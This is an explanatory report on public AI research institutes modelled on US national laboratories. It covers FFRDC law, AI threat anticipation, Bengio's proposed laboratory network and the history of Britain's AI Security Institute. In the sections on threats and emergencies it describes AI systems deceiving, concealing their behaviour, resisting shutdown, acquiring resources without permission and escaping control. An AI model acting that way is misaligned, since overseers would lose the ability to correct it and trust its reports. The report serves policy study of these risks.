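# Public AI research institutes on the model of national laboratories

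## What is a national laboratory, and what would one for AI be?

Public AI research institutes are government bodies that study what advanced artificial intelligence can do and what harm it may cause. Britain opened the first, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. The United States followed within months with a centre in its Commerce Department, first called the US AI Safety Institute and renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Both are small compared with the companies whose products they test. Some researchers and policy groups have proposed larger, longer-lived institutes modelled on the national laboratories that the United States built for nuclear weapons and later for energy and space research.

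The institutes mostly test frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability of their time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their usual method is the capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, and they are most interested in tasks that could cause serious harm. An evaluator might ask a model to break into a practice computer network, or to find the mistakes in a procedure for growing a virus. A model consists of an enormous set of numbers called its weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, study its inner workings and alter it. Everyone else can only send it requests through the developer's service and see its responses.

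### How a US national laboratory works

A federal agency, the sponsor, has a need that will last for years, so it signs an agreement with an outside operator, which may be a university, a non-profit organisation or a company. The operator runs the laboratory and hires the scientists, who therefore work for the operator rather than the government. The sponsor supplies most of the money each year from the funds Congress grants it.

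The arrangement grew out of the Second World War, when Los Alamos and Oak Ridge worked on the atomic bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021), many people believed then, as they do now, that the government's rigid rules made it hard to recruit and keep technical talent. Contractors are exempt from many of the federal limits on pay and hiring, which is a large part of the arrangement's appeal for AI. The Federation of American Scientists, in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, reports that new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the pay cap that applies to most government workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. But Congress and the sponsor still control the laboratories' budgets, and federal pay freezes in the early 2010s extended to the contractors'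 laboratory staff.

Most of these laboratories, including sixteen of the Department of Energy's seventeen, have the legal form of a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes them as institutions that depend on federal support but are run by contractors. The earlier version of the report said that the government owned them, but some contractors own their sites.

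Federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) vary widely in size. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics counted 41 of them in *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* (2026). They spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, all but about $0.5 billion of it federal money. The Center's figure for fiscal 2015 is $18.5 billion, not adjusted for inflation. In 2012 Los Alamos had about 10,700 staff and a budget of $2.2 billion, while a biodefence centre with the same legal status had 150 staff and $20 million. Some FFRDCs are not laboratories in the ordinary sense. Of the 42 that existed in July 2021, 27 were research laboratories, 10 produced studies and policy analysis, and 5 helped agencies design and buy complex systems. A proposal for "an FFRDC for AI" could therefore mean almost anything from an office of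 analysts to a laboratory the size of Los Alamos, and nobody can judge it without knowing its budget.

### The legal tests

Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (48 CFR 35.017) governs federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). It defines an FFRDC by its purpose, which is to meet a special, long-term research need that neither the agency's own staff nor its ordinary contractors could meet as effectively. An FFRDC gets unusual access to government data, suppliers' proprietary data, and federal employees and facilities. It must act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It may not use its privileged position to compete with private firms.

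An agency that wants to create one has to satisfy ten conditions, which the regulation lists under *Establishing or changing an FFRDC*. Several are procedural: the agency publishes notices, informs the White House science office, sets up cost controls and obtains the approval of its own head. Another bars the centre from mass production unless a law authorises it. The conditions that would matter most for AI are these:

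- No existing source can effectively meet the need.
- The government has enough expertise of its own to judge the centre's work.
- The mission is clear enough to separate the centre's work from work that others should do.
- The sponsor keeps its support reasonably steady.
- The operator is autonomous, or a separate unit of its parent organisation, and has no conflict of interest.

The condition about expertise means that an agency that knows nothing about a subject cannot rely on an FFRDC to supply that knowledge, because nobody on the government side could tell good work from bad. A national laboratory for AI would therefore need something like the US centre alongside it, and the Federation of American Scientists' plan gives the centre that role.

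The wording of these rules is changing, but the tests are not. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the older procedure required at least three public notices over 90 days. The government's new model text, part of the *FAR Overhaul*, asks for one notice at least 90 days ahead. The law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that virtually all agencies already follow the model texts, and that the council that writes the regulation formally proposed the new version of this part on 18 September 2026, with comments due a month later and no date for a final rule.

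A sponsoring agreement lasts at most five years, and the sponsor can renew it for up to five more after a review. The sponsor considers whether the need still exists, whether someone else could meet it, and whether the centre has stayed effective, independent and reasonably cheap to run. If the sponsor does not renew the agreement, another agency may take the centre over, or the sponsor winds it down. Renewals can continue for decades. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was still operating in 2021 under a contract from 1964. Starting a new centre takes longer than the 90-day notice suggests. The Commerce Department announced its cybersecurity FFRDC in April 2013 and awarded the contract to run it 17 months later.

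### Who decides what: the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

NASA's only FFRDC is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which the California Institute of Technology manages. NASA sets strategic goals, and JPL fits its long-term research to them. When NASA invites proposals for a mission, JPL may compete to lead it or take part. JPL may also suggest missions that NASA has not asked for.

The Mars rover Perseverance is an example of this division of responsibility. In 2011 the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, recommended that NASA begin a mission to bring samples back from Mars. NASA decided to send a new rover and gave JPL the task of building it and managing its operations. JPL's engineers decided how to build a machine that would survive the trip.

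For AI, a sponsor might ask the laboratory to find out within a year how much the newest models would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The laboratory would choose the models, volunteers and experiments. It would also be free to raise a danger the sponsor had not thought of, and that freedom may be the most important part of the arrangement for a body meant to anticipate threats.

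### The record

It is hard to show that this way of running laboratories produces better research than the alternatives. *Federal Security Laboratory Governance Panels* (Howieson, Clavin and Sedenberg, 2013), a study for the White House science office, compared FFRDCs with university-affiliated centres and with laboratories run by civil servants, which make up over half of the roughly 80 major federal laboratories for national security. Because other researchers had doubted that patent and citation counts reflect how well such laboratories perform, the study relied on expert opinion, gathered through four panels in April and May 2012 and a series of further discussions. Of the 70 people consulted, 57 came from the laboratories, their managers or federal agencies. Howieson, Clavin and Sedenberg worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which itself operates FFRDCs (*What Are FFRDCs?*).

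The panellists saw excellent and poor laboratories under all three legal forms, and advised against moving every laboratory to any one of them. They said FFRDCs had more freedom over hiring, firing and pay, while laboratories run by civil servants tended to cost their customers less. They thought the decisive factors were high technical quality and trust between the laboratory's leaders and the sponsor. In their account, the best sponsors decide only what work is needed and let the laboratory decide how to do it. Panellists from every type of laboratory complained that their sponsors' leaders lacked the technical knowledge to do this well.

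Their favourite example was Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs for the Defense Department. It has a ceiling on staff and sponsor funding, wide discretion over which projects to pursue, and fairly little federal oversight. Their bad example was the National Nuclear Security Administration's oversight of the nuclear weapons laboratories. The agency prescribed procedures in detail and kept over a hundred federal employees at each site. Livermore had 130 in 2012, while JPL, with a similar budget, had 30. An earlier review had called the agency's relationship with its contractors "dysfunctional", but the National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) found that it had since improved.

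All this testimony comes from insiders, and laboratory directors can be expected to want less supervision. Congress and its auditors have worried that there is too little. The Congressional Research Service lists their concerns: how well agencies oversee the centres, whether the centres take work away from private firms, whether agencies award the operating contracts without competition, the condition of the buildings, and whether centres drift into work outside their original purpose. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Federal Research* (2008) that agencies had no established forum for comparing how they supervised their FFRDCs. Three of the agencies that GAO examined generally opened the operating contracts to full competition, while the Defense Department consistently awarded its contracts without competition. The law permits this when the department can justify it, but an operator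 that never has to compete has less to fear from a renewal review.

The two sets of complaints are connected. The Energy Department increased its oversight after criticism of its management, and complaints of micromanagement followed. Some panellists consulted by Howieson and colleagues described an accumulation of new rules, each a response to a single incident somewhere in the system. Similarly, as sponsors divided budgets into smaller, shorter-term pieces, directors took on work for other agencies to keep their core staff employed, which an auditor could reasonably call mission creep. When competition brought new operators that included for-profit companies to Los Alamos and Livermore, the two contracts together cost about $200 million a year more, and staff turnover rose for a time.

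### Five kinds of body

People often use "institute", "laboratory" and "centre" for organisations with quite different powers. The differences that matter are who employs the staff and whether the organisation can make a company do anything.

| Kind of body | Who runs it and who pays | What it can require of an AI company | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratory | Usually a contractor, with long-term money from a sponsoring agency | Nothing by virtue of its status | Jet Propulsion Laboratory |
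| Unit inside a ministry | Civil servants, from the ministry's budget | Nothing, unless a law gives the ministry powers | Britain's AISI |
| Regulator | Officials acting under a statute | Whatever the statute allows, such as information, changes or fines | EU AI Office, for some models |
| Think tank | A private organisation, on grants, gifts and contracts | Nothing | Brookings Institution |
| Private non-profit evaluator | A private organisation that tests models itself | Only what the company agrees to | METR, in California |

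The British institute is a unit inside a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US centre is a unit inside the Commerce Department. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and is also a regulator, enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

These categories overlap somewhat. Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) that produce studies do much the same work as think tanks, but with better access to secret information, and a private non-profit such as the Institute for Defense Analyses can run several of them. A regulator can also sponsor an FFRDC, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. This last arrangement deserves attention for AI because it combines a regulator's legal powers with research staff who can be paid outside the civil-service scale.

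### What would be different about AI

The existing laboratories mostly study things that the government owns or orders. Los Alamos designed the weapons whose behaviour it had to predict, and JPL builds its own rovers. Frontier models, however, belong to private companies, and the FFRDC rules do not oblige a company to hand over its model weights or let a laboratory test a model before release. The special access in the regulation helps with data that the government or its suppliers already hold. A laboratory for AI would have to get any other access by agreement or under another law, or work on models whose weights are public.

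It could also train its own models, but the Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of building an industry-scale model from scratch at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Testing existing models is much cheaper, though it still takes millions of dollars a year in computing. Choosing an operator is also difficult. The regulation allows an industrial firm to run an FFRDC, and the companies that sell frontier models employ many of the people with the right experience, but those companies could hardly meet the conflict-of-interest condition in a laboratory that judges such models.

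The mission would also be difficult to write down, because it has to be definite enough to satisfy the acquisition rules and loose enough to still apply after several generations of models. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022), a Stanford blueprint for an institute shared by several allied countries, suggests getting around this problem by starting under a cooperative agreement, a more flexible form of federal funding. FFRDC status would be considered only once the institute's functions and research agenda were settled.

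## What could a public institute contribute to anticipating AI threats?

Anticipating a threat from AI means finding out what harm AI may cause, how soon, and how severe it could be, early enough to act. The work has six steps: describe how the harm could happen, find the capability it depends on, test models for that capability, project the trend, warn the people who can act, and prepare countermeasures. AI-assisted cyberattack is a useful example because British officials and outside researchers have already attempted every step, and the relevant information is scattered among companies, intelligence services and academics.

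### From a scenario to a countermeasure

Security specialists call the first step threat modelling. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's definition of it as a structured way of identifying how different attackers could use frontier AI to produce specific outcomes, in that case catastrophic ones. "Criminals use AI" is too vague to test, but a researcher can break a more specific scenario into stages, such as a gang of moderate skill using a model to enter a hospital's network, lock its records and demand a ransom. Intelligence services and security firms know the most about how real gangs work. Academics and other outside experts can help choose which scenarios are worth studying. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* describes an exercise in which 64 experts assessed five national-scale AI threats to Australia,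 using the method of Britain's national risk assessment.

To find the capability that matters, someone has to work out which stages of the attack AI would make easier. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of attack, dividing each into stages with a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. They treat the expected harm in a year as the product of four factors:

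*number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm triples to $60 million, although neither change looks dramatic by itself.

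The team first estimated the factors for a world without AI, using threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. For one scenario, they then asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if a model could solve test problems of a given difficulty. Language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other eight. In seven of the nine scenarios, 2025 models raised the expected harm. The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and disagreed more as the test problems got harder, so the estimates are weakest for the future models that matter most. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They justify the exercise by arguing that a capability score is a poor measure of risk. A model that is better at finding software flaws adds little harm if a gang's main difficulty is collecting the ransom.

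The third step needs the models themselves, which the companies hold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) explains how the British institute tests them. In each task, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a practice system. To measure how long a human expert would need, AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. From a model's results it calculates a time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. Every model gets the same limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per task, which keeps the results comparable but means they understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

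AISI projects the trend by fitting an exponential curve to the best models' results over time, though it says the curve is neither a prediction nor a law. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. At the first rate the horizon would nearly triple in a year, and at the second it would grow almost sixfold. Two later models then exceeded both trends. By then the tests were also becoming too easy, since only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and the newest models solved nearly all of them.

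Expert intuition has not been a good alternative. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a survey in which most virologists expected no model to surpass a top team at laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched top virologists by 2025.

Intelligence services make a different kind of projection. For *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, combined classified intelligence with industry, academic and open sources. It judged fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely up to 2027. Models have since completed simulated attacks on whole networks in AISI's tests, but these results don't show that the judgement was wrong, because the networks were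 small, nobody was defending them, and the models started with access already gained. A sound projection needs both AISI's measurements of models and the NCSC's greater knowledge of attackers and the defences they would meet.

The next step is to warn people. On 15 April 2026, the week after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, two British ministers used AISI's results in an open letter to business leaders. The letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), called Mythos "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any model AISI had assessed. It also gave the doubling time as four months, without AISI's reservations. A week later the communications regulator, Ofcom, wrote to operators of essential services that Mythos was "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. When other people report an institute's findings to the public, the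 institute has some reason to check their drafts.

The last step depends on the companies that write software and the organisations that run it. The ministers asked boards to discuss cyber risk, rehearse their response to an incident, get a basic security certificate and sign up for the NCSC's alerts. The ministers said officials already recommended these measures against ordinary attacks, so the warning mainly added urgency. OECD's *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026) reports that in May the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent software updates.

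There is little time for such preparations. AISI found that one open-weight model, which anybody can download, trailed the leading models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. When a developer withholds a dangerous model, the gap is roughly the time defenders have before attackers can download something similar.

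### Why a public body?

The simplest argument for a public institute is financial. Egan and colleagues call AI risk "a public problem in private hands". The leading American developers have published frameworks for managing dangerous capabilities, but these are voluntary, and they become more expensive to follow as the dangers become real. Extra safeguards cost money, and delaying a release helps competitors. In 2024, for instance, Google promised to report its systems' capabilities publicly. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro the following year, it published a brief safety document three weeks late and a fuller one more than a month after the release. Delays of a few weeks use up a good part of a four-month warning.

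A company can show restraint despite commercial pressure. The law firm Wiggin reports in *Cyber Security* that Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release and gave it only to selected users, including AISI. But even a company that behaves well chooses whom to warn, and outsiders may take its warnings about its own product for advertising.

Warnings about AI threats are also a public good in the economist's sense, because one person's use of a warning leaves no less for anyone else, and the supplier cannot easily exclude those who have not paid. A hospital that buys nothing from AI companies still benefits from hearing that attacks are about to get easier. Since the producer cannot charge most of those a warning helps, a market will probably produce too few warnings. This is also the usual argument for public weather forecasting.

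Judging some threats also requires secret knowledge. A company cannot tell whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous unless it knows which details matter, and those details are classified. Anthropic has worked with the US nuclear weapons agency on this problem since early 2024, according to Egan and colleagues. AISI lists the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's defence laboratory and the national security community among its partners. This argument for a public institute is strong for nuclear weapons and some biological and cyber threats, but weaker for fraud or unreliable software, where the relevant facts are mostly public.

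Finally, a public institute such as AISI can compare models from several firms by giving them the same tasks with the same limits. A developer can test a rival's released product, but the rival has little reason to share an unreleased one. The comparison therefore needs an outsider, though not necessarily a public one. METR, a private non-profit evaluator, also compares models, and AISI checked its own results against METR's, from which it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. A state institute adds access to secret information, direct contact with ministers, and funding that does not depend on donors or on the companies it tests.

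### Bengio's network of laboratories

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, proposed an international network of public AI research labs, a more ambitious idea than a testing institute. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) starts from the possibility that regulation will fail somewhere. Some countries will have weak rules, some companies or armies will cut corners, and criminals will ignore the law. If one of them creates a "rogue AI", a powerful system that pursues harmful goals whether or not a human intended it to, people will need a defence. Bengio's summary on his website, *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, calls this defence a "plan B".

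The defence would include AI systems at least as capable as the attacker, and a network of laboratories in several democracies would develop them. Bengio gives several reasons for having many laboratories:

- Computer viruses and biological ones cross borders, so several governments may have to deploy a defence together.
- If democracy collapsed in one member country, or its laboratory lost control of a system, the other members would have comparable AI with which to respond.
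- Independent groups try different approaches, and they can build on one another's results if they share them within the network.

The laboratories would be non-profit because investors would push for market share, which discourages sharing and can tempt a company to sacrifice safety. Bengio gives the example of an AI that cannot act on its own, which would be safer than an autonomous one but have fewer commercial uses. Governments would provide most of the money, but the laboratories would be independent of any government, since a government might use the technology against other countries or its political opponents at home. The network's rules would forbid members to use AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set their safety standards, and perhaps pool computing and some of the funding. It would also work with a global body, possibly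 linked to the United Nations, so that countries outside the network could receive some of the safety methods. Useful by-products, in medicine for example, would go to universities and industry.

The laboratories would keep their work on defences secret, because an attacker or a rogue AI with internet access could design around published defences. Bengio also expects a rogue system to come from the latest published research, so the defenders would have to stay ahead of what is public. *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, addressed to a US government advisory committee in August 2023, separates this classified work from general AI safety research, which universities would conduct openly. Bengio suggested the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence) as possible members. Their security agencies would help the laboratories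 understand threats and put the defences in place.

The hardest part of the proposal is combining independence with secrecy. Governments would supply the money and presumably the security clearances, and their security agencies would be close partners. A government that disliked a laboratory's direction could withdraw its money, clearances or cooperation. Outsiders could not easily check that a member was obeying the ban on seeking dominance, because the work would be classified. Bengio responds that members would negotiate the funding jointly and enforce the rules on one another, which might work as long as no member gained a decisive lead.

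Having many laboratories also creates risks that the proposal does not account for. They protect the network if one fails, but each extra site that holds secret methods or powerful models is another place to steal them from. Bengio also admits that nobody yet knows how to build an AI guaranteed to be safe, so the defensive systems could themselves become the danger. More laboratories might make such an accident more likely, although they would also make it easier to survive.

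### Studying the environment as well as the threat

Scenario work finds only the threats that somebody thought to describe. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at Los Alamos, propose studying how AI changes the technical environment in which people create threats of every kind. They point out that it is often easier to warn of a class of threat than to work out how to build a threat of that class. They also worry that a list of separate dangers suggests a country is safe once it has dealt with them.

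AI has sped up some areas of science far more than past trends suggested. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy in predicting the most complex protein structures rose from about 14% to 32%. By one calculation, it would have taken until the 2070s at that rate to reach what the AI system AlphaFold achieved within a few years. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation, a gain that better hardware alone would not have delivered until 2045. An analyst in 2015 would have had no sound basis for predicting either result, even knowing that such forecasts were uncertain. Yet defence planning assumes that science will move at a familiar pace over the decades a submarine or missile stays in service.

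The second part of the argument is that AI agents could make long shots much cheaper to try. Suppose a problem takes several specialists to solve but the solution is easy to check, as with a new method for factoring large numbers, which some codes rely on being hard. By the paper's estimate, a team of six mathematicians might spend a million dollars to produce one promising long shot. AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. The search can then be worthwhile even if each attempt has a tiny chance of success. This holds only if the attempts are really different from one another, and it does not help with problems where checking an answer means building and testing a weapon.

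Generous and colleagues conclude that the government has to try running 100,000 agents on a supercomputer, since no theory predicts what they would discover. They propose an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computing facility at the national laboratories where agents would look for new threats and for defences against them. It would have its own organisation, insulated from the laboratories' older procedures. They also want a machine with no connection to outside networks for studying rogue AI, and teams ready to respond if a system escapes control.

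The Los Alamos laboratory funded this work, and the paper's main recommendation would bring money and computers to laboratories like Los Alamos. The claim that adversaries are already, or soon will be, producing tens of thousands of military breakthroughs a week is, in the paper's own words, a guess. Still, the point about unforeseen threats does not depend on that guess. A public institute could reasonably develop scenarios for the threats it can describe and search more broadly for those it cannot. The search is harder to turn into a useful warning, because "something in cryptography may break" gives a bank no specific steps to take.

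### Preparing for an emergency

Some warnings will come too late to prevent an emergency. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examine three possible emergencies in the United States: a company loses control of an AI that is speeding up its own development, a foreign state steals a powerful model's weights, and someone removes the safeguards from a downloadable model to make a biological weapon. For each, they ask whether the government would detect the danger, whether the information would reach senior officials, and whether those officials could respond.

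They found gaps at every stage. Under the reporting rules of the time, a company had to share the results of formal safety tests, but it did not have to report something alarming that an engineer noticed in ordinary work. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not see why an AI that is good at AI research is a security problem. Their ten recommendations include regular interviews with company staff, a hotline whose operators understand AI, inspectors based inside the companies, as in nuclear power stations, and emergency drills. Theft and public release differ from the other dangers because nobody can recall the weights afterwards, so nearly all the useful work has to come first.

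Later studies suggest that progress has been slow. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no agreement on the best warning signs of a loss of control, and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. The Future Society, a policy organisation, notes that California, New York and the European Union have adopted requirements to report AI incidents, but that no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee has applied the country's existing four-phase emergency system to AI, from prevention and early warning to recovery.

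In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) try to supply the missing thresholds with a method that American intelligence developed during the Cold War. Analysts list the indicators that would precede an attack, such as troop movements, and then watch for indications, meaning evidence that one of these is happening. The seven indicators for AI include deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Warning levels run from 0 to 5. At level 1 the behaviour appears only in research, at level 3 it shows consistent patterns across several real deployments, and at level 5 attempts at correction no longer work.

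The warning scale gives officials a common vocabulary, which they need. But satellites can photograph troops without an army's consent, while most evidence about an AI system is on its developer's computers. Concealment is also one of the indicators, but a system that concealed its behaviour well would keep the warning level low. An institute using the scale would need its own access to the companies' systems and its own tests for deception.

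### Objections

Companies see new models first and know them best, because they have every intermediate version, the training records and the engineers. An outside tester sees only what the company provides, when it provides it. After AISI had reported on Mythos, it received a newer version of the same model, which became the first to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. An institute may therefore always be assessing an older version than the one the company has.

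The reply is that understanding a model is only part of understanding a threat. Murray and colleagues' calculation requires the number of attackers, their habits and the state of the victims' defences, and an AI company has no special knowledge of most of these. Companies can also pass on what they do know. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that they share the accident scenarios they develop internally, so that governments can use them in response plans and exercises. This reply works only if companies cooperate or the law compels them to.

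A second worry is that defensive research spreads dangerous knowledge. Egan and colleagues describe how Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign toxins so that they evaded the screening software of companies that sell synthetic DNA. The researchers worked with industry and government on fixes, but some were still incomplete weeks after the work became public. A government facility that searched for new weapons at scale would hold a far more valuable collection of such discoveries, and rival states might respond with searches of their own. Institutes can reduce the danger by disclosing that a weakness exists without publishing the method, and by keeping the most sensitive work on isolated machines, but fewer outsiders can then check whether the warning is right. Telling software companies about cyber flaws early is usually worth the risk, because they can often fix them quickly. The case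 for secrecy is stronger for pathogens, because a new vaccine takes much longer to distribute than a software update.

Public bodies may also be too slow. Generous and colleagues, who work inside the system, say that slow procurement and a shortage of computing power keep the most powerful models out of much defence work. The Commerce Department took 17 months to choose an operator for its cybersecurity centre, more than twice the time by which downloadable models now trail the leading ones. Yet the ministers' letter about Mythos appeared within about a week of the announcement, because AISI already had the staff, tests and access it needed. Speed seems to depend more on whether an institute exists before the emergency than on whether it is publicly owned.

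Governments also have conflicts of interest, and this may be the most serious difficulty. They want their own AI companies to succeed, and their armed forces want to use those companies' models. A ministry may dislike an alarming report if it promotes the industry, or accept one too readily if it wants more power over the industry. Egan and colleagues warn that heavy rules based on speculative risks could hold back American firms without restraining their foreign competitors. An institute can lessen both biases by publishing its methods, stating its uncertainty and letting outside scientists repeat its work where that is safe.

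## How was Britain's AI Security Institute set up?

The British institute began as a temporary team. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses, like the one behind ChatGPT. The government wanted the taskforce to help Britain build and adopt such models as well as make them safe, but safety soon became its main focus. By September the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November, when Britain held an international AI summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute.

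Most of the early work was recruitment. According to a timeline on the AI Security Institute's website, the taskforce spent its first 11 weeks assembling an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, hiring professors from Oxford and Cambridge, and agreeing four research partnerships. By the end of October 2023 it had tripled its research team's capacity. By February 2024, ten months after the April announcement, it had hired 23 more researchers and begun testing models before their release. In May 2024 the institute had more than 30 researchers and announced an office in San Francisco, where it expected to find more of the people it wanted to hire.

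### From safety to security

In February 2025, the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. A minister told Parliament that the new name "better reflects" priorities the team had always had, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025). The minister described these as serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Freedom of speech and what counts as bias were not central to the institute's work, and the department dealt with them elsewhere.

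The claim of continuity is mostly right. The tests the institute published in May 2024 already covered cyber, chemical and biological dangers, the abilities of AI agents, and how well the models' safeguards worked. But the old name implied a broader remit. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, quotes the government's definition of AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. Harm from biased recruitment software would fit that definition but plainly falls outside the new remit. No equivalent institute covers such harms. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes many regulators with partial responsibility for them and no single body to co-ordinate the work.

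The word "Security" in the institute's name is slightly misleading, since the institute still studies dangers that involve no attacker, such as a model that evades its developer's control. A more practical change than the new name came in March 2025, when the institute set out a programme of technical solutions to misuse and loss of control. Until then it had mainly measured dangers, and now it would also try to reduce them.

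### "A startup in government"

The AI Security Institute describes its design with this phrase or a close variant. In practice, the government has hired senior people from AI companies and universities, placed them inside a ministry, and given them unusually direct access to the Prime Minister.

In June 2026, the institute's leaders came from government, industry and academia. The chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. By then the institute had more than 100 technical staff, about three times as many as two years earlier.

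*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. An American national laboratory avoids this difficulty by having a contractor employ the scientists. Britain kept the institute's staff in the civil service and relied on other attractions, which the institute advertises as priority access to leading models, plenty of computing and an urgent mission. These may work well for people who want to spend a few years in public service, but they are less certain to keep an experienced evaluator for a decade, as a national laboratory is supposed to.

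Leung ran the institute's technical side while also serving as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, which gave the institute a direct route to the head of government. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung's advisory work also covered economic growth, including the creation of "AI Growth Zones", where the government encourages the building of data centres. An adviser who wants the industry to invest in Britain has some reason to avoid a quarrel with the companies the institute tests. Nothing suggests that this affected any result, but a separate organisation would have avoided this potential conflict of interest.

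### A new ministry and new leaders

For most of its life the institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, merged that department with the business and trade department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). Ball wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026) that Burnham had scattered responsibility for technology policy across government. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now attends Cabinet and has posts in both the Cabinet Office and the merged department. At the end of November the institute's website still named the old science department as its parent.

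The leadership changed at about the same time. Henry de Zoete was director by early September, and in late November he and Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) jointly as the institute's directors. Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and a part-time fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Within about six months, the institute had a different director, its technology chief had moved to a part-time role, and its parent ministry no longer existed. These changes could be harder for the institute than for most organisations because it depends on personal trust with a few companies.

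### Mandate, research and money

The institute's mandate is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Narayan described its work more modestly in a written answer of April 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), as building an evidence base to inform the government's decisions. The institute therefore has only an advisory role.

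In June 2026 it gave these examples of its research areas:

- **Cyber misuse:** how much AI can help someone carry out an attack.
- **Safeguards:** whether the protections on a model prevent misuse.
- **Alignment:** how reliably a system behaves as its makers intend, and how to improve this.
- **Control:** how people can supervise a system that is somewhat misaligned.
- **Autonomy:** whether a system can do AI research, copy itself, manipulate people or otherwise escape control.
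- **Human influence:** how AI could change people's views and reduce their independence.
- **Societal resilience:** how society can withstand the spread of AI through critical sectors.

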